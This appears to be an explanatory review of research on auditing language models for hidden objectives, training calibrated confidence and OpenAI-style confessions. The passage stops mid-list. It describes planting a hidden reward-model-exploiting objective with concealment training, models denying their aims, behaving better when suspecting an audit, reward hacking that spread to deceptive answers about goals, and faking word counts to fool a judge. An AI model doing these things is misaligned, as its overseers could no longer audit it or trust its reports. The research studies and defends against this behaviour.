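Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared penalizing length only in correct answers with penalizing it in all answers. With both penalties, a small model's accuracy in mathematics rose with length, then levelled off or fell. A larger model with the penalty on all answers solved 24.7 per cent of the problems in a 2024 competition, using about 6,600 tokens each. Without a penalty, it solved 19.5 per cent, using over 12,000 tokens each.

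With the longest reasoning, the model's most common answer to each problem was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. A length penalty can therefore change an estimate of the model's belief that relies on repeated sampling. Nohara and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, and they graded only final answers and working code, so the effect on false claims in the reasoning is also unknown.

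## An audit for a training objective the auditors could not see

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could find a background reward without knowing what to look for. One group of its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, reward models were said to favor recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it belongs, and a style of variable name that Python programmers normally avoid. The researchers had invented all 52 biases, so they knew what the auditors should find.

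### Planting the objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. It had three stages:

1. *Documents.* The model learned to predict the text of invented documents describing the 52 biases.
2. *Preferences.* The model wrote several answers to each of many ordinary requests, and another model counted how many biases each answer exploited. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. (Anthropic had originally used example answers and reinforcement learning here.)
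3. *Concealment.* An automated questioner tried to make the model reveal its aim. A second round of DPO trained the model to prefer answers that hid the aim.

The researchers kept five biases out of the second stage by discarding any example where those biases were relevant. They wrote 100 prompts for each of these five and for each of five of the 46 biases used in training. The second stage made the model exploit both groups more often, although the model had only read about the withheld five. This suggests it had learned a general aim rather than just a list of habits. A model that had learned to act out whatever its documents described might also pass this test, but its answers would be distorted in the same way.

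Before the third stage, the model was open about its aim. When the questioner asked why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, it cited "a bias in the reward models used during our training process". After the third stage, it answered the same question by saying it simply found the odds format helpful. It now almost never admitted its aim, even when the questioner already knew what the aim was.

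The earlier confession was honest because it matched what the model had learned, but it was not truthful because the biases the model had learned about do not exist. One of the 52 invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that RLHF has flaws. A model that wanted to please reward models therefore had a reason to deny wanting to please them.

### Four teams and their methods

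Four teams of auditors had a few days to find the objective. Three could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it.

This is limited evidence that access to the weights and the data helped. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the same three teams had both.

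Searching the training data was powerful here because the documents stated the biases outright. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd place could search for passages with a similar meaning, find a document about reward models and recipes, and use it to find the other biases.

Behavioural tests need no access to the data. The auditor guesses at a habit and writes prompts where that habit would be out of place, such as a request for a fish soup recipe. The tests can confirm a habit but do not explain it. They can also contradict a model's account of itself. Another of the invented biases was adding unnecessary decimals, and in one conversation from the replication, the assistant denies having any hidden agenda and writes that July has "31.0 days".

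A third method is to read the model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's researchers found features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even during harmless requests.

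Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar feature among the 20 most active ones in their model. It responded when the model read the invented documents, and also when the model showed habits that seem unrelated: putting a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama the feature responded to text about chemistry and machine learning, and the researchers aren't sure that finding it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer.

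The auditors could also get around the concealment training, which had covered only what the model said as an assistant. When they had the model write the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it complete a description of the assistant from outside, 11.4 per cent did. At these rates, an auditor needs about 250 user messages or 25 descriptions for a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer. Both techniques failed almost completely on the replication, so their success depends on the details of the concealment training.

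A newer method, from *Diff Mining* (2026), looks for tokens that a model favours more after training than before. Applied to the audited objective, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. "AI" also ranked near the top, which hints at the common theme. The method requires a copy of the model from before the training, so developers can usually use it but outside evaluators often cannot.

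### Audits by AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same game to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and read its features. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. Searching the data and reading features were key to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rates may be lower on other models.

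These rates limit how much reassurance a clean audit can give. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses auditors who find such objectives 42 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditors find nothing, the evaluator's estimate should fall only to about 6 per cent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and a secret preference for Russian interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on documents describing it and two on conversations demonstrating it. One model in each pair then received mild training against confessing, and the other received stronger training that explicitly penalised confessions.

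An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
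| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the second, third and fourth rows of the table would show no gain over conversation alone. The agent often failed to use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue plain text, it never did so. Pushing activations towards honesty made the audits worse because the models then reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults.

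The planted behaviour most like GPT-4o's sycophancy was deferring to users who are wrong. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with conversation alone, and in 41 with the summaries. Flattery was much easier to find because it appeared in ordinary answers. The agent could also misread good evidence, as when it diagnosed sycophancy from summaries describing a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation.

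A model may also behave better because it suspects an audit. In a transcript that Anthropic published in 2026, a model reasons that its hidden goal is to sabotage the company. It then refuses an unauthorised request, which would have reassured an auditor who read only the refusal, but it had first considered that refusing might build trust if the request was a test.

One response is to make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic gave an auditing agent the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This raised the audits' average win rate for realism from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but did not significantly change how often the audited models cheated.

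### Training a model to admit its objective

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make models answer honestly when an auditor simply asks. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. The model answers the question correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model tells the truth.

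Li and colleagues tested the trained model on four long tasks. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, which cost far more. The developer's instructions contained the secret objective and told the model to keep it confidential. The results are summarised with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model admits every secret objective and never admits one it does not have. The score rose from 0 for the original GPT-4.1 to 0.98 for the trained model. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The training did not make the model less likely to carry out the secret objective.

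Two variations help explain the result. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and not on the false answers, it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already say whether its previous answer was true 99 per cent of the time, so this training had no dishonesty to correct. The other variation used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to make admissions that matched the facts but contradicted its beliefs removed most of the benefit, and much of it returned when the admissions matched its beliefs instead, even though they contradicted the facts. The model seems to have learned to report what it believes, which is what an evaluator trying to undo inflation wants.

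The order to keep the objective secret was a developer's instruction, so some of the confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the original model followed the developer 72 per cent of the time and the trained one 61 per cent. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

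Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, reports that training on honest answers to unrelated prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent, and that adding instructions to be honest raised it to 65 per cent.

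Samuel Marks, who co-led the original audit and whose group ran this comparison, thinks such training works and carries over to new situations, but only if it covers cases where the model would otherwise have lied. This is a serious restriction for background rewards, because a developer would have to train on the questions where the reward distorts the model's reports, and may not know which those are. Marks also says his group tried reserving a marked part of each answer for honest statements, which did no better than making the assistant more honest in general. He still expects some version of the idea to work.

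#### Detecting lies

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect lies. Given one lie and one truthful statement, a model asked to classify its own statements ranked them correctly 82 per cent of the time. The best method, which used a model trained for honesty as the judge, reached 88 per cent. Probes and other methods that use a model's internals did worse. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five probes it tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, which is one reason to distrust probes.

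Even a perfect lie detector would miss paltering like the shopping chatbot's because, as Anthropic points out, a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving question whether the models in such tests are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may repeat it without believing it. They examined seven families of models trained to lie and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A detector may therefore fail on such a model because there is no lie to find. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say.

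### Planted objectives and ordinary rewards

A planted objective gives auditors a known right answer, but it is easier to find than most background rewards. Anthropic's model was trained on documents that described its own biases, and ordinary RLHF leaves no such documents. If raters prefer confident answers, that preference appears in the training data only as thousands of separate choices, and an auditor would have to notice the pattern across them.

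In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had mild training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For this second group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two points. Learning from conversations is closer to ordinary training, though even those conversations deliberately demonstrated a single behaviour. *AuditBench* adds that such narrow training may change a small, readable part of the model, while unwanted behaviour from ordinary training may be more spread out.

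In another respect, the planted objectives are harder to find than a reward for length or confidence. Researchers trained these models to deny their aims, whereas rewarding length or confidence doesn't directly reward denial. The effects of such a reward also appear in ordinary answers, where a developer can measure them by comparing models trained with and without it.

But a model trained with such a reward may be unable to report it. Li and colleagues put the objective in the model's instructions, so the model could repeat what it had just read. They warn that a model that learns an objective from examples may pursue it without being able to put it into words. Such a model may be sincere when it says it has no hidden aim. Even if it fully disclosed that "raters liked confident answers", the evaluator would not know whether to subtract five points from a report or 20.

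An experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, comes closer to ordinary training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the researchers made documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks 1 per cent of a model's training text. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in these ways. As the model began to cheat, it also began to answer deceptively when asked about its goals, although no one had trained it to conceal them. This did not happen in runs that penalised cheating. When the researchers added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but deception and other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

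## Adding a calibration score to the reward for correct answers

A developer can add a proper scoring rule to a model's training so that the model is rewarded for stating its confidence honestly. But this second reward, added to the one for correct answers, can distort the answers themselves. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes the problem for a student who takes a multiple-choice test and also earns money for predicting whether each answer is right. A student who doubts every plausible option but knows that another is wrong may earn the most by choosing the wrong option and predicting that it is wrong.

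In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a combination that avoids this, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and states its confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

Let *p* be the model's belief that its answer is right, and *q* the confidence it states. The expected Brier penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

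*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence to state is *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns most by giving the answer it considers most likely. If it gives one answer a 60 per cent chance and another 30 per cent, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

The reward for correct answers is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest report of 60 per cent confidence earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

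Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score also fails. An answer that the model considers 50 per cent likely to be correct then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 from a deliberately wrong answer. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under different calibration penalties when a correct answer earns 1.

| Belief | Brier, weight 1/3 | Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier, weight 2 | Log score |
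|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, a model gets the most reward by giving up on any question where its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct. With a double Brier penalty, the cut-off is 50 per cent.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model keeps its incentive to answer correctly if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. Any bounded scoring rule can meet this condition if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. The log score cannot, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

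Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the result to rewards in which the bonus for being right can itself depend on the confidence. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Neither honesty nor effort ever costs the model anything if and only if

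1. *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* are equal at every confidence (call their common value *h*(*c*));
2. *h*(*c*) is never positive; and
3. at the lowest confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions reward honesty. The expected reward changes with *c* at the rate *p* *f*′(*c*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*c*), which equals *h*(*c*)(*c* − *p*). If *h* is negative, this rate is positive when *c* is below the model's belief *p* and negative when it is above, so the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*. The third condition ensures that effort doesn't lower the expected reward. An honest model's expected reward rises with *p* at the rate *f* − *g*, which is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only has to check it there. RLCR just passes, because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. A log score also passes if the developer reduces its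 weight to about 0.19 and keeps every confidence between roughly 0.5 and 99.5 per cent.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives RLCR's reward differently, by averaging over decisions to answer or abstain. Suppose a bet with threshold *t* wins 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong, so it is worth taking when the model's probability that the answer is right exceeds *t*. A model that states confidence *q* takes every bet with a threshold below *q*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its winnings are *q* − *q*²/2 if it is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling both gives RLCR's reward. Stating a confidence under RLCR is therefore equivalent to choosing which bets to accept, so the report is tied to a probability the model would act on.

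### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

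| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correct answers only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

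Results were similar after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR solved 72.7 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72.9 per cent for training that rewarded only correct answers, and cut the calibration error from 26 to 10 points. On unfamiliar subjects it cut the error from 49 to 25 points, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

The comparison with the second row overstates RLCR's advantage, because that model never had to state a confidence during training. The third row is a fairer test because it uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict which answers were right. RLCR's calibration error is only 3 or 4 points lower than that model's. On unfamiliar subjects, however, RLCR's confidence is more informative, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the separate model.

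RLCR also asks the model to write out its doubts before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking a model rewarded only for correct answers to write out its doubts lowered its error from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 points without writing them out. The reward cut the error from 38 to 9 points for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 36 to 23 for Qwen3-8B.

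An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also checked for overconfidence without using the correct answers, by asking the model the same question several times. If it answers "Paris" with 70 per cent confidence on some attempts and "Lyon" with 60 per cent on others, its confidences add up to 130 per cent, although at most one answer can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100 per cent. On unfamiliar questions its totals were often higher, but still closer to 100 than those of the model rewarded only for correct answers.

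### Giving up on hard questions

In theory, a badly designed reward will make a model stop trying to answer questions it finds hard. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task, where a model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. When trained with the log score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. But on HotpotQA, accuracy with the log score fell only to 59.5 per cent.

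Tan and colleagues found the same failure on ordinary questions with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B. The table shows its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The double penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the last two rewards both brought accuracy close to zero, and an evaluator who looked only at calibration would have missed these losses.

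Meeting the conditions did not always protect accuracy. A model trained with one reward that meets all three, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, solved 33 per cent of the easier problems in that mathematics set, while a model rewarded only for correct answers solved 53 per cent. Rewards that meet the conditions can also lead to errors in stated confidence in different directions. If a rule penalises a slight overstatement of confidence less than an equal understatement, models trained with it tend to be more overconfident than those trained with the Brier score.

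In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used RLCR's reward to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent and its calibration error from 53 to 9 points. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. In theory, a deliberately wrong answer never earns more than an honest attempt, but the expected advantage of trying is only *p*², where *p* is the model's believed chance of being right. When *p* is 0.2, the advantage is 0.04, which a little noise in training could hide. Reducing the weight on the Brier penalty to a third raises it to 0.15. With that weight, accuracy was 44.5 per cent and calibration error 31 points. Much of the apparent calibration under the full weight probably came from wrong answers given with almost no confidence.

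Xuan and colleagues recommend a reward that keeps right and wrong answers further apart. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²], which is never below 1, and a wrong one earns −β₂*q*², which is never above 0. Accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5 per cent, with a calibration error of 30 points. The two weights have to be equal, however, because the best confidence to state satisfies

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (β₁/β₂) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

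If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a belief of 0.60 maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.75. The ratio of the weights distorts the report in the same way as the ratio of the values of a pound did for the expert who owned shares.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Another way to protect the answers is to avoid training them on the calibration score. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed. The model could not improve its score by answering badly, so they could safely use a log score, with limits to keep it finite.

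Training Llama 3 8B on trivia questions with the calibration score added to the reward cut its calibration error from 35 to 2 points, while accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. In the same comparison, Leng and colleagues' two corrections for reward models that favour confidence left errors of 33 and 36 points. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 45 to 11 points, but not to common-sense questions, where it was 28 points before training and 29 after.

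In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a model for accuracy and calibration at once but give each its own reward. They argue that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. Calibration requires lowering the model's average confidence, but making right answers more common raises it, because right answers usually come with higher confidence than wrong ones.

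Their proof overstates the conflict because it holds accuracy fixed when working out which direction calibration pushes the model. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its average confidence is 95 per cent when it is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong. If training raises its accuracy to 60 per cent and those two averages stay the same, its overall average confidence rises from 90 to 91 per cent, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 to 31 percentage points.

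The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, the reward for a correct answer adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward adjusts only those of the confidence tokens. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, including the 2024 AIME competition.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error |
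|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 57.4% | 37 points | 40.0% | 52 points |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 14 points | 32.8% | 22 points |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 13 points | 41.6% | 19 points |

RLCR's seven-point drop on AIME amounts to about two of the competition's 30 problems, and the average loss was less than a point. RLCR also reduced accuracy on programming tasks, from 32.0 to 26.7 per cent on one set, where DCPO scored 31.4. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from their own method, average accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and the calibration error doubled to 26 points.

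As Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's reward for confidence is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, rather than the squared distance. The target combines whether the model's answer is right with the share of its eight answers to the same question that are right. Suppose the two count equally and the model is right 60 per cent of the time. The target is then 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Stating 0.8 gives the smallest average distance, so a model trained to the optimum would overstate its confidence by 20 percentage points.

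Damani and colleagues also tried separation, but got a different result. They took the model rewarded only for correct answers and applied the Brier penalty to its stated confidence and the analysis before it. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, but the calibration error on HotpotQA was 8 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. Separation preserves accuracy, but it is not clear that it makes the reports more honest.

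### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that training finds the report with the highest expected reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that a common training procedure does not find it. In a test with random events and a proper score, dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, produced a calibration error of 24 points. Without that step, the error was 0.2 points.

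For example, suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance and the model's reports are all close to 0.70. Raising the report improves the Brier score at a rate of 0.6 if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of 1.4 if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these effects cancel, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two adjustments equally large, so the more frequent outcome has the larger overall effect and the report drifts towards 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left out the division.

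Training also cannot reward a report that the model never makes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model in this kind of training learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If a model reports "95 per cent" every time, there is no lower number to reinforce.

The proofs also assume a grader that checks each answer. If the grader marks a tenth of right answers wrong, a model that is 80 per cent sure of its answer scores best by reporting 72 per cent, the chance that the grader will accept it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences could act as the grader. The model would then learn to report how likely people are to approve of an answer. It could report 90 per cent for a popular answer that it thinks is only 50 per cent likely to be true.

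Rewarding calibration is harder still when an answer has several parts. Pęski and Stewart show that if people earn money for each correct answer on a test, no added payment can get them to honestly report the probability that their total will pass a cut-off without distorting some of their answers. A payment can, however, get them to honestly report their expected total without distorting their answers. By analogy, a developer who rewards a coding agent for each test its program passes should ask the agent how many tests it expects the program to pass, rather than how likely the program is to pass at least eight out of ten.

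Finally, no other reward may depend on the stated confidence. Suppose a reward model's grade adds 0.2*q* to RLCR's reward. The expected total is then *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + 0.2*q*, and the best confidence becomes *p* + 0.1, by the same formula as for an agent seeking approval. A model that believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being correct would then report 0.70.

A bonus for the answer itself, whatever the confidence, can instead change which answer the model gives. Suppose the model gives its best answer a 50 per cent chance of being correct and the user's favourite 20 per cent, and agreeing with the user earns 0.25. With a reward for correct answers only, the best answer still has the higher expected reward, at 0.50 against 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. Under RLCR, the user's favourite has the higher expected reward, at 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 against 0.25. The model would give the worse answer and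 honestly report 20 per cent confidence in it. RLCR protects less against this bonus than a reward for correct answers only whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1, because it multiplies the better answer's advantage by their sum.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on both a proper calibration score and a reward for human preference. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C comes closest, but its adjustment for confidence is not a proper score. Sahoo rewarded agreement and confident wording without a calibration score, and proposed a calibration penalty only as future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) combines a Brier-based score with rewards for correctness, format and matching a separate estimate of the model's confidence, but includes no reward for human preference. The 10-point inflation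 in the example is therefore a prediction. A researcher could test it by adding to RLCR a bonus that rises with stated confidence at a known slope, and checking whether reported confidence rises by half that slope.

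## OpenAI's confessions: a separate reward for an honest report

In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool a grader who didn't count. When asked for a report on its answer, the model admitted that it had not kept to the word counts.

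OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write this second report, called a *confession*, on request. The answer still earns the usual mix of rewards for correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and its content doesn't affect the answer's reward.

### Two outputs and two rewards

A developer requests a confession through a system message, which is an instruction from whoever operates the model rather than from the user. The confession covers the model's last answer and has three parts:

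1. a list of all the instructions, constraints and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them; and
3. a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model grades the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and all the uncertainties are included. It has no answer key showing whether the model really complied, so its grade has to be based on the answer and the evidence in the confession. OpenAI points out that if developers had such a key, they could simply penalise the violation.

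*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the separate reward for an honest report to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in, collect the reward for the tip and keep the proceeds of the offence. Suppose a cheating answer has earned a reward of 1, and a confession earns another 1 if the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of admissions and 50 per cent of denials, admitting the cheating earns an average total of 1.9, and denying it earns 1.5. If the trainer took back the answer's reward after every admission, admitting would earn only 0.9, and the model would learn to deny.

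The reward for the answer is already fixed when the model writes its confession, so it doesn't change which report earns the most. In the same way, owning shares doesn't change which forecast earns a forecaster the most if the forecaster can't influence the share price.

The confession's reward must not affect the answer either. Suppose the judge accepts an admission of an obvious fault 90 per cent of the time, but accepts a true claim of full compliance only 80 per cent of the time because such claims are harder to check. If the confession's reward also trained the answer, the model would gain 0.1 in expected confession reward by committing the fault and admitting it. OpenAI therefore applies this reward only to the confession, much as DCPO applies its calibration reward only to the tokens that state confidence.

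### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model can fool the confession judge just as it can fool any other reward model. Barak and colleagues argue that it will usually be honest anyway, because honesty is "the path of least resistance". Their example is a programming task where the model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a program that properly passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, even if denying the trick would fool the judge half the time, admitting it earns more on average as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time.

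Let *v* be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. The model earns more reward on average by admitting a fault when *v* is greater than *d*. Barak and colleagues expect *v* to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so, and checking one named fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. This is plausible for blatant cheating. But *d* depends on how well the judge finds faults without help, and it is close to 1 for a fault the judge cannot see.

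*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a similar threshold in models trained with reinforcement learning on logic problems. It predicts that a model will stay honest if the reward for honesty divided by the reward for bluffing is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's success rate before this training. For a model that succeeds 66 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 1.5. Each starting model's honesty changed near its own threshold, as predicted. Some runs just below it became less honest at first and then recovered, because the model got better at the task. These results support the assumption that expected rewards decide whether a model learns to be honest.

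### A judge that could not count words

The company tested the argument by training a model with a deliberately weak judge, which graded both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the trained model learned to exploit the judge's poor counting with tricks such as the false "(12)". The judge's ratings of the answers rose while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. But the confessions improved, and by the end of training the model confessed to nearly 100 per cent of its violations.

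This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade the answers can still grade confessions. However, the fault was easy to verify once the model had pointed it out, since the judge only had to count the words in one sentence. OpenAI also did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement that reward caused. Its researchers expect that confessions would not have improved without it, but one critic thinks they might have, since a model that learns to cheat may also get better at recognising cheating.

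An independent reproduction used Qwen3-8B, with a model half its size judging the answers. Over 100 training steps, the answers fooled the judge slightly more often and the confessions became more honest. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report honestly while another reward encourages it to cheat. It didn't test whether a weak model is good enough to judge confessions, because a program graded them by counting the words.

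The cheating was also partly artificial. Qwen did not discover the trick, so the prompt included an instruction to put a word count after each sentence. Before training, it already wrote the requested number instead of the real one in 95 per cent of cases, perhaps because it had misunderstood the instruction. Other models without confession training made far fewer false reports when the prompt required them to number every word before confessing. Most of their errors seem to have come from not checking, which honesty training would not necessarily correct.

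### What changed after training

OpenAI tested the trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, disobedience and scheming, none of which resembled its confession training. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. It would mean that the model confessed to 91 per cent of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, but 56 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

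Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. They gave a judge a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and had it sort the confessions into five categories. The model could:

- admit that the behaviour had made its answer fail an objective;
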